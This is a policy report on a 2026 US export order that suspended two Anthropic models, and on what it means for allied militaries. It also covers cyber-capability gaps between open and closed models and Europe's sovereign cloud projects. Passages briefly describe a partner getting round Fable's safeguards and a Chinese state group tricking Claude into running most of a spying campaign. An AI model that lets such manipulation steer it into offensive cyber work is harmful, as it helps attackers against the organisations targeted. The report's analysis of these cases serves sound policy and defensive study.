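At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

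Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that customers got no transition period.

All other Claude models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and this limited the damage. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations can have built anything important on it, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. The same directive applied to a model that a headquarters had relied on for a year would have done far more harm, so the episode is weak evidence of how a deeply dependent force would cope.

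Washington restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Their foreign employees could also use the model, so a French engineer at an approved American bank had access while France's cyber agency did not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

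On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for its foreign Glasswing partners.

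### What the government said and what Anthropic said

Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia and similar countries would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, found a way round Fable's safeguards. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

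Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could spot the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write one working demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence.

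Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has given less detail about its own findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports no technical findings from the hearing.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export-licence applications, but Kessler testified that a letter of this kind does not need their formal sign-off. Officials responsible for alliances therefore had no guaranteed chance to object.

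To have its models restored, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of misuse, and computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests, which then go to the older Opus 4.8. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Foreign customers got back a slightly more restrictive model, and only Washington had taken part with Anthropic in deciding what it should refuse.

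### How a letter became a worldwide ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's office, normally publishes lists of controlled goods and technologies and the countries to which exporting them requires a licence. It can also tell one company privately, by letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used this method before to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

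Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau demand a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

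Controlling access to a running service was also new. Someone who uses Fable online never receives the model. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the bureau's powers to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if the bureau already had those powers.

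Commerce's best reply is probably that enough access to a model could amount to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. When a company in the United States gives a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program, the regulations do not count it as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct much of the original source code from it. Reproducing a model through distillation is similarly laborious.

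The courts may never settle the question. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

These legal doubts would help a customer of an online service more than a ministry with an air-gapped system. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers a model's weights the clearest case for export control, because they are the technology itself. To install Gemini in a German military data centre, Google has to send the weights there, and it has to send new ones for every upgrade. An air-gapped system therefore gives a ministry the best protection against an overnight switch-off, but it also gives Washington its strongest legal power over the next upgrade. A Biden-era rule briefly put weights on the control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, but another letter could restrict weights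 without a new rule.

### Who decides who gets the next model

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to handle such problems by agreement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may show such a model to the government up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order expressly bars reading this process as authority for compulsory licensing.

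The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable cyber tools, including covered models, but it does not mention allies.

The voluntary process soon became hard to refuse. On 26 June, the day of the first Mythos exemption, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government did not need an export order to get this limit. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path set out in the executive order.

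By mid-July the US government was also approving the lists of organisations that may use the most capable cyber models, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, according to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House described the process as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that.

Critics on both sides of American politics call the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the executive order had in fact created compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the same case from the left, and adds that officials could use secret rules to reward friends and punish enemies. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous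 model, but says Congress should set the conditions and let courts review each decision.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still secret. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says the biggest AI companies have read it but most open-source developers have not. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies struggling to understand the trusted-partner scheme. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

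### Where allied governments stand

An ally that wants a restricted American model therefore has to satisfy both a company and the US government, under rules it has not seen. Even before the export order, Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, the restricted cyber model that Anthropic announced in April. That is a long delay when the aim is to find software flaws before an enemy does. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, nevertheless described the June controls as "teething problems", the United States Studies Centre reported. He also told a defence conference that the country should build some ability to act independently in AI.

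Britain reportedly lobbied for a list of approved countries, which would be the simplest remedy, but no such list is public. In September the White House tried to see new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, which suggests that the order of access is not settled even for the closest ally. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that allies discussed the problem only informally at NATO's July summit in Ankara.

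President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 leaders' meeting with the heads of AI companies at Evian, five days after the letter. He also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, privately. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* judges that the session with the companies avoided the directive and settled nothing, although G7 leaders did discuss a trusted-partner arrangement. Macron responded more concretely in July, when he and Friedrich Merz agreed to study a shared European command system. Such a system could not have kept Fable running, because it would replace Palantir's layer and not the model.

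In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to help design a national frontier model. Announcing such plans is a much smaller financial commitment than training the model.

RUSI's stronger point is that a foreign government can prepare for a published rule and challenge it, but can do neither with a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are published in the AI Act.

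### The week Ukraine lost American intelligence

Washington had withheld a digital service from a country at war once before. After Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended arms deliveries to Ukraine and then, by 5 March, intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to a US government portal that supplied Maxar's commercial imagery. Washington resumed intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukrainian negotiators in Jeddah accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

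Ukraine kept its American rocket launchers throughout the pause but lost some of the information used to aim them and to warn of Russian attacks. During the same days, Russian troops recaptured most of the Ukrainian-held pocket in Russia's Kursk region. They had already been gaining ground there, so it is hard to tell how much of Ukraine's loss the pause caused.

The two cases differ most in motive. American officials openly used the intelligence pause to push Ukraine into negotiations, whereas nobody in Washington presented the Anthropic order as pressure on allies. Only the Ukrainian case therefore shows that an American administration will withhold a service from a friendly state at war to change that state's policy. Ukraine has no alliance treaty with the United States, so Germany or Japan could reasonably expect better treatment, but neither could be certain of it.

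The pause also showed the value of a second source. France said it was still sharing its own intelligence, and Maxar said its other government customers decided for themselves whether to share the images they had bought. The pause hit hardest where Ukraine had relied on an account that Washington paid for and controlled. A ministry that gets an AI model through an American military programme would be exposed in the same way, even if it could have bought the same model commercially.

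### What would keep working

What keeps working after a cut-off depends on how the ministry gets its model and what it loses. A supplier might be ordered to stop service, it might keep serving the old model but withhold new ones, or the United States might block replacement chips. The table shows how each event would affect the four delivery routes. Its entries are inferred from contract terms, the June episode and how such systems run, because neither that episode nor the Ukrainian pause lasted long enough to show what would still work after a year.

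| Route | Event | After a day | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Order to stop | Covered models stop; others may continue | Still off without a licence | Still off without a licence |
| | No updates | No change | Probably one release behind | Supplier may have retired the old model |
| | No spare chips | No change, since the supplier owns the chips | No change | No change, unless the data centre is on allied soil |
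| Sovereign cloud on American software | Order to stop | Cloud software probably runs; closed American models may stop | Software licences have probably lapsed | Only what the ministry has moved elsewhere |
| | No updates | No change | Runs, with unrepaired security flaws | Too risky for sensitive work |
| | No spare chips | No change | Little change | Somewhat less capacity |
| Air-gapped licence | Order to stop | Machines run, but the supplier's operators may leave and the right to use the model is in doubt | Runs only if the ministry's staff can take over | Faults that only the supplier can repair |
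| | No updates | No change | Probably one release behind | Several releases behind |
| | No spare chips | No change | Little change | Somewhat less capacity |
| Weights the ministry holds itself | Order to stop | Works | Works | Works, if the ministry has its own engineers |
| | No updates | Works | Works; the ministry can retrain it | Behind, unless another developer publishes a better model |
| | No spare chips | Works | Little change | Somewhat less capacity and no room to grow |

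The sovereign cloud row is the least certain. The only figure available is the Swedish estimate of up to 30 days, and it concerns sanctions, which reach further than an export order on one model. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on the sovereign cloud and lost that cloud, it would still have the model but would need another cloud to run it on.

An air-gapped system would give a ministry time after a cutoff, but how much would depend more on people than on software. If the ministry's cleared engineers had learned to do the work of Google's operators, the machines could probably run for months. The ministry might have no right to use them, but under attack it might well do so anyway and deal with the contract dispute later.

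Losing access to new American chips would probably take the longest to cause trouble. The installation that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 has 64 chips, in eight machines of eight chips each. If one chip in twenty failed each year, a rate assumed here only for illustration, the ministry would lose about three chips in a year. Seven of the eight machines would still run if technicians could move working chips between them, but as few as five might if they could not. Buying one spare machine at the start, for roughly $800,000 at the price Leicht assumed, would cover the loss. It would not help a ministry that needed to double its capacity in a crisis, when the American chip supply would matter most.

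Missing a model update harms cyber defence long before it harms office work. Many systems also need security patches for their ordinary software more urgently than they need a new model, and the same supplier provides both.

For a defence ministry, the June order was more like losing an update than being fully cut off, because every older Claude model stayed available. A fallback model on domestic machines would have covered the gap for office work at little cost, but it would not have replaced Mythos.

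### One quarrel or a lasting precedent

Much of the evidence suggests that the order arose from an isolated quarrel. Lutnick withdrew it completely after 18 days. It applied to two models from one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the order to celebrate his department's break with Anthropic. Washington also had a strong commercial reason to end the ban quickly, since a long one would have frightened foreign customers away from every American supplier.

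Although Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote on 26 June that he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and Kessler's testimony in July treated the power to impose controls as a standing one. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and still held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the ban so that it could collect users' citizenship, which means the company may be able to apply a future order to foreigners alone.

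The first reading fits models that are already on general sale. Washington has shown little interest in cutting off access to them, and doing so would be expensive for American companies. For the newest and most restricted models, the precedent looks lasting, because the government's say over early access continued for months after the order ended and came to cover a second company. These models matter most in cyber defence, so allied ministries should plan for Washington to control who gets access first, even if they think another cutoff unlikely.

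Several developments would help settle the dispute. A second letter, this time to a company on good terms with the White House, would be the most telling, because it would disprove the idea that June was a private quarrel. Publishing the framework would show whether allied governments may receive covered models and on what conditions. If Congress enacted the Remote Access Security Act, it would remove most of the legal doubts about controlling an online service, while a court ruling for Legion would increase them.

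Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he planned to send such letters to other developers and, if he meant to apply the control generally, whether he would do so through public rule-making. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked what standard the department had applied and whether it had tested every model against it. Knowing the standard would be especially useful to allies, because a ministry could then judge in advance which models it might lose.

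Without Washington's help, allied governments can record how many days their cyber agencies wait for each restricted model an American company releases. They can then compare that with the wait for American organisations. Australia's first wait was about sixty days. If the gap shrinks to nearly nothing over the next few releases, June was an exception. If it stays at weeks or grows, the delay is policy, whatever the framework turns out to contain.

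## What a military loses by using a model some months behind the best

Australia waited about sixty days for access to Mythos Preview. A ministry that relies on downloadable (open-weight) models usually waits longer for the same ability, because the developers of those models need several months to catch up with the best closed ones. An officer who wants a report summarised will hardly notice the difference, but a cyber agency may miss flaws that an enemy with a newer model can find.

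### How long open models take to catch up

The simplest way to measure the gap is in days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability and finds the first day a publicly sold closed model matched it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

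Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, a closed model that the June export order took offline. If Washington had never lifted the order, allies could still have downloaded an American model of similar general ability by December.

Raschka's figures for the gap rise by one day every day until a better open model appears, so they are lowest just after a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The figures also leave out models that the laboratories have not released.

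The gap between open-weight and closed models looks wider in cyber security than in general ability, where the research group Epoch AI puts the average since January at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

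In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at an estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

How far a model lags depends heavily on the test. In August GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Epoch AI's broader index still put it half a year behind the best models. Open models do not always lag most in cyber security, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

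*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the larger gap is probably the better guide to how an open model would do on a ministry's classified work.

A ministry's own delays add to the lag. Even NATO's quick security approval of Maven took almost six months. A force that takes that long to approve each new model could gain more by halving the time than by switching to a better supplier. The same approval process also delays American models on air-gapped networks, so the difference between the two routes is smaller in practice than Raschka's figures suggest.

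### Kimi K3 against the American models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest picture of what a lag means in cyber security. It reports on a joint British-American test of the model in July 2026, days before Moonshot published the weights.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and scores them on how far they get towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

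The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the route in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers called the assessment preliminary because it used few benchmarks, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

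The difference of 11.5 steps represents only a few months of progress. In April, AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same network. It averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three attempts out of ten. Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, averaged 16. K3's average of 17 therefore puts it three to five months behind the closed models on this test.

Small differences in how reliably models complete each step can also make a large difference to whether they complete a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if the model gets any one of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about one attack in five, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete nearly three in four. Real models can go back and try again, so this is only an illustration.

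### The hardest network

AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in, and it follows many of the practices that security specialists recommend.

AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy cyber-intrusion test (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 to its first outside partners in late June, and GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October, less than four months later.

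The newer Astra model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions of AISI's test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) repeats AISI's caveats that the model ran without its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. A second evaluator, Irregular, found a smaller improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 15% to 30% on its medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones, and that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the most difficult.

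An open model has since closed part of the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two on three new networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

General scores would have misled a ministry here. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched the model, an independent tester scored it at 55 on a general index and GPT-6 Astra at 53. A buyer relying on those scores alone would have thought the open model slightly better. Cyber agencies therefore need to test models themselves on networks like their own.

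### Whose model a cyber defender has to match

How much a cyber defender loses by using an older model depends on which model its attackers use. If a ministry and its attackers both run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the ministry's model is as good as theirs, even though it is months behind the frontier.

Attackers already use open models. Axios reported in August that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Even late access to a closed American model would give a ministry a head start over such attackers. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months and an ally gets a restricted model after two, the ally has two to five months to find and fix flaws in its systems before an equally capable open model is available.

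However, some enemies can use models that are better than open ones. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing most of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. So an attacker can sometimes use an American model that Washington is withholding from an ally. Chinese agencies may also get Chinese models early, since Z.ai at first planned to give GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

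The K3 results in July showed that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing, a month earlier, that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. By December, however, K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 on some networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards attack ability largely as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, it will keep spreading as open-weight models improve.

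### Do poorly equipped states resemble poorly equipped companies?

The balance between attack and defence online depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation, and those costs vary greatly between actors. This is Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of a 2017 article in *International Security* by the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who disputed the common assumption that attackers have a permanent advantage because they need only one way in while a defender must guard everything. Murphy and Stone, in a 2025 paper, studied the organisations for which the costs are highest. These "trailing-edge" organisations have little money and old computer systems, so AI strengthens their attackers while they cannot use AI defences. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea to states, and place a country that loses access to the best models on the trailing edge too.

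The extension only partly works. The organisations Murphy and Stone describe are short of money and staff, and a better model would not supply either. A defence ministry that has lost access to a model may still have good engineers, who can do a lot with an older one. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, before attackers who knew about the flaw could exploit it. Today's open models are much stronger than any model available then.

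Slayton's argument about costs applies better here. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier AI is already finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A ministry with a six-month repair backlog would gain little from a newer model that adds to it, whereas one that repairs within days could fix every flaw the model finds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a case in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox flaws after developers had published the fixes but before users received them. The best defence against such attacks is to deliver fixes faster, which does not require a frontier model.

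A state also differs from a company because it contains both strong and weak organisations. Its signals-intelligence agency could use the best model on the day it arrived, but a small hospital could not, even if Washington allowed it. However, the agency can find a flaw once and send the fix to every hospital in the country. And when an American company with Mythos fixes a flaw in a browser or operating system, every ally that uses that software benefits.

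That outside help does not extend to software that only the ally uses. France cannot expect American defenders to look for flaws in Arcadia, its army's command system. French engineers would have to either search the code with a weaker model on a secure machine or show it to a stronger American model. A country that builds its own military software therefore has more to lose from a lag in cyber ability than one that buys Maven, unless it can arrange to use the best models on secret code.

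Woodward and Rogoyski also write that AI does not yet give attackers a way into organisations whose basic security is sound. The Zero Energy results weaken that claim, at least for networks that nobody is monitoring. The NCSC noted in March that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and AISI has not yet reported how the models it tested would fare against alert defenders. The missing experiment is one in which a frontier model attacks a network and a team using an open model defends it. A ministry would learn more from that about how much a lag matters than from another test of attackers alone.

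### Work that does not need the newest model

In most military uses of language models, no opponent is making the task harder. A captured supply order is no harder to translate when the enemy has a better model. The benefit of using a better model is also limited, since it adds little when a translation is already accurate enough to act on.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers some evidence that the loss is small for most staff work. Using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete, it puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which means closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.7 times as long. Mozilla concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but few staff tasks take one person longer than a day.

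The data behind such estimates usually count a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for a movement order. Suppose 500 officers each ask a model eight questions a day. If it makes a serious mistake in 3% of its answers, they would receive 120 bad answers daily, and a better model with a 2% error rate would still give them 80. Officers would have to check the answers from either model, so software that links each statement to its source document might help them more than the better model would.

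Published test results support only the first row of the table below. The other rows are inferences from how armed forces use these systems.

| Work | Does a better enemy model raise the standard? | What else limits the result | Probable cost of a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in the force's own networks | Yes | How fast staff can repair them | High |
| Writing military software | Indirectly, through attacks on its flaws | Testing and security approval | Moderate |
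| Translating and summarising documents | Hardly | Military vocabulary and access to the right files | Low |
| Logistics | Hardly | Accuracy of stock and transport records | Low |
| Fusing sensor data | Somewhat, through better decoys and jamming | Sensors, data formats and specialised software | Low for the language model |
| Planning operations | Possibly | Commanders' judgement and time | Unknown |

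Translation depends more on training in a particular language than on general ability, as Ticino's adapted Apertus model showed. Logistics staff need correct records of fuel and spare parts, and conventional planning software can do the calculations. Data fusion depends mostly on other kinds of software.

A lag of some months may matter more for analysing imagery. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind the best on a test of reasoning from photographs of partly assembled furniture. Assessing damaged bridges and vehicles from images may require similar skills, though an intelligence service could train a specialised model for that instead.

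Planning is the hardest case to judge. If a better model let an enemy staff produce sound plans in half the time, a slower staff could lose the initiative, and the same logic would apply as in cyber defence. But commanders also have to understand a plan, choose it and pass it on to their units, and a newer model may not speed up those steps much.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that businesses, which face a similar choice, will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. Much military staff work is also repetitive.

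### A trial that would measure the difference

None of these lag estimates covers military translation, staff work, logistics or data fusion. Armed forces may have compared leading and lagging models on these tasks and kept the results secret. A ministry that has not could do so cheaply, because engineers can swap the models inside NATO's version of Maven.

The trial could be run during a headquarters exercise. Each staff team would use the same software and documents, with either a current frontier model, the best open model the ministry is willing to use, or a model from a year earlier. The officers would not know which model they had. Another group would get the open model with better access to documents and automatic links to sources, to show how much integration matters compared with the model itself.

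Every team would translate the same captured papers, write an intelligence summary and replan supplies after the loss of a bridge. Judges who did not know which model each team had used would time each task and count the serious errors that officers failed to catch, because the main question is whether staff notice the models' mistakes.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of serious translation errors from a 3% rate, at the usual level of statistical significance, the ministry would need to test each model on about 1,500 documents. It could do that outside the exercise with archived material. An exercise has far too few teams to detect such a small difference in planning, so the ministry would have to repeat it over several years or accept that it can only detect large effects.

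The trial should cover the languages and documents that the force expects to meet in war, including poor scans and intercepted speech. If the open model with better document access does as well as the frontier model, the ministry can spend its money on data connections and training. If the frontier model still does much better, the ministry has found a task outside cyber security for which access to the best model is worth paying for.

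## Why Europe's sovereign cloud projects fell short

Armed forces need computers and cloud software to run any AI model. A defence ministry can own the few dozen chips its most secret work requires, but logistics, personnel and training systems usually share a larger cloud, which in Europe is usually American. Since about 2010, European governments have sought a cloud that no foreign government could search or switch off. They have financed new companies, founded an association, drafted a security certificate and encouraged local firms to run American software under licence.

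European cloud providers' share of their home market nevertheless fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed near 15% since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70%. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the European leaders, hold 2% each.

European companies more than tripled their cloud revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. If they had kept their 2017 market share, they would have earned almost €18 billion in 2024 instead of about €9 billion.

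European cloud providers' exact market share is uncertain. Synergy's figures for 2021, in Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*, start from 27% instead of 29%, and TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reports a later fall to 13%. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives a drop from 26% to 10% by 2020, which is hard to reconcile with either. All these sources show a steep fall, and the European Commission was still using 15% in June 2026.

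### Cloudwatt and Numergy

France tried first, with a project called Andromède. The government wanted a single national cloud company, but the software firm Dassault Systèmes quarrelled with its partner, the telecoms operator Orange, and left. In 2012 the state backed two companies instead. Orange and the defence group Thales formed Cloudwatt, while the operator SFR and the computer maker Bull formed Numergy. Each had a planned capital of €225 million, a third of it public money.

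The two companies offered much the same service, renting out computing and storage in French data centres, and had the same public shareholder. Neither found many customers, and French press reports put their annual sales in the low millions of euros. Orange bought out its partners in Cloudwatt in 2015, and SFR soon took full control of Numergy. When Orange closed Cloudwatt in early 2020, it offered to move customers to its newer service, Flexible Engine, which ran on technology from China's Huawei.

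In 2012, French hosting firms including OVH objected that the state was subsidising new competitors when it could have bought from existing companies. OVH, now OVHcloud, later reached annual revenue of about €1 billion.

### Gaia-X

Germany's economics minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in October 2019. France joined, and in June 2020 the two governments introduced 22 founding members, half from each country. The project became a non-profit association in Brussels in 2021.

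Gaia-X writes rules that let companies check one another's cloud services and exchange data on agreed terms, which it can do without owning servers. For example, a German parts maker might want to share production data with a French customer that uses a different cloud. Each company's cloud provider publishes a signed, machine-readable description of its service, including where it keeps data and which country's law applies. A clearing house checks the description against Gaia-X's rules and issues a digital credential. The companies' software reads the credentials and transfers the data only if the recipient meets the owner's conditions.

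The Gaia-X association admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Alibaba and Huawei as members but reserved board seats for companies based in Europe. Scaleway, a French cloud provider, left in 2021 in protest at the influence of large foreign companies. Frank Karlitschek, head of the German software company Nextcloud, called the project a "paper monster".

Defenders of Gaia-X answer that it was never meant to be a cloud company, and the original plan supports them. The German government's 2019 founding paper described a "federated data infrastructure" that would connect existing providers. Catena-X, the car industry's data-sharing network, grew out of the same effort and is in use, and Gaia-X was still issuing new versions of its rules in late 2025.

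Ministers presented Gaia-X as Europe's answer to American dominance of the cloud, but its rules for exchanging data could not provide an alternative to American suppliers. A defence ministry that used Gaia-X credentials to compare suppliers would still need a European supplier able to do the work.

### What American law can reach

Storing data in Europe does not by itself put it beyond American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. The act covers any data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider under American jurisdiction. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages, and the provider can challenge it.

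The CLOUD Act is used in criminal investigations. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about FISA, the American law on foreign intelligence surveillance, because the ministry's communications are an obvious intelligence target.

If only the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider ordered to hand over data can surrender only scrambled files. This works well for stored documents but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process a question and any attached documents in readable form. Whoever controls the machine may be able to read them while it does so. Chips with protected memory reduce this risk, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

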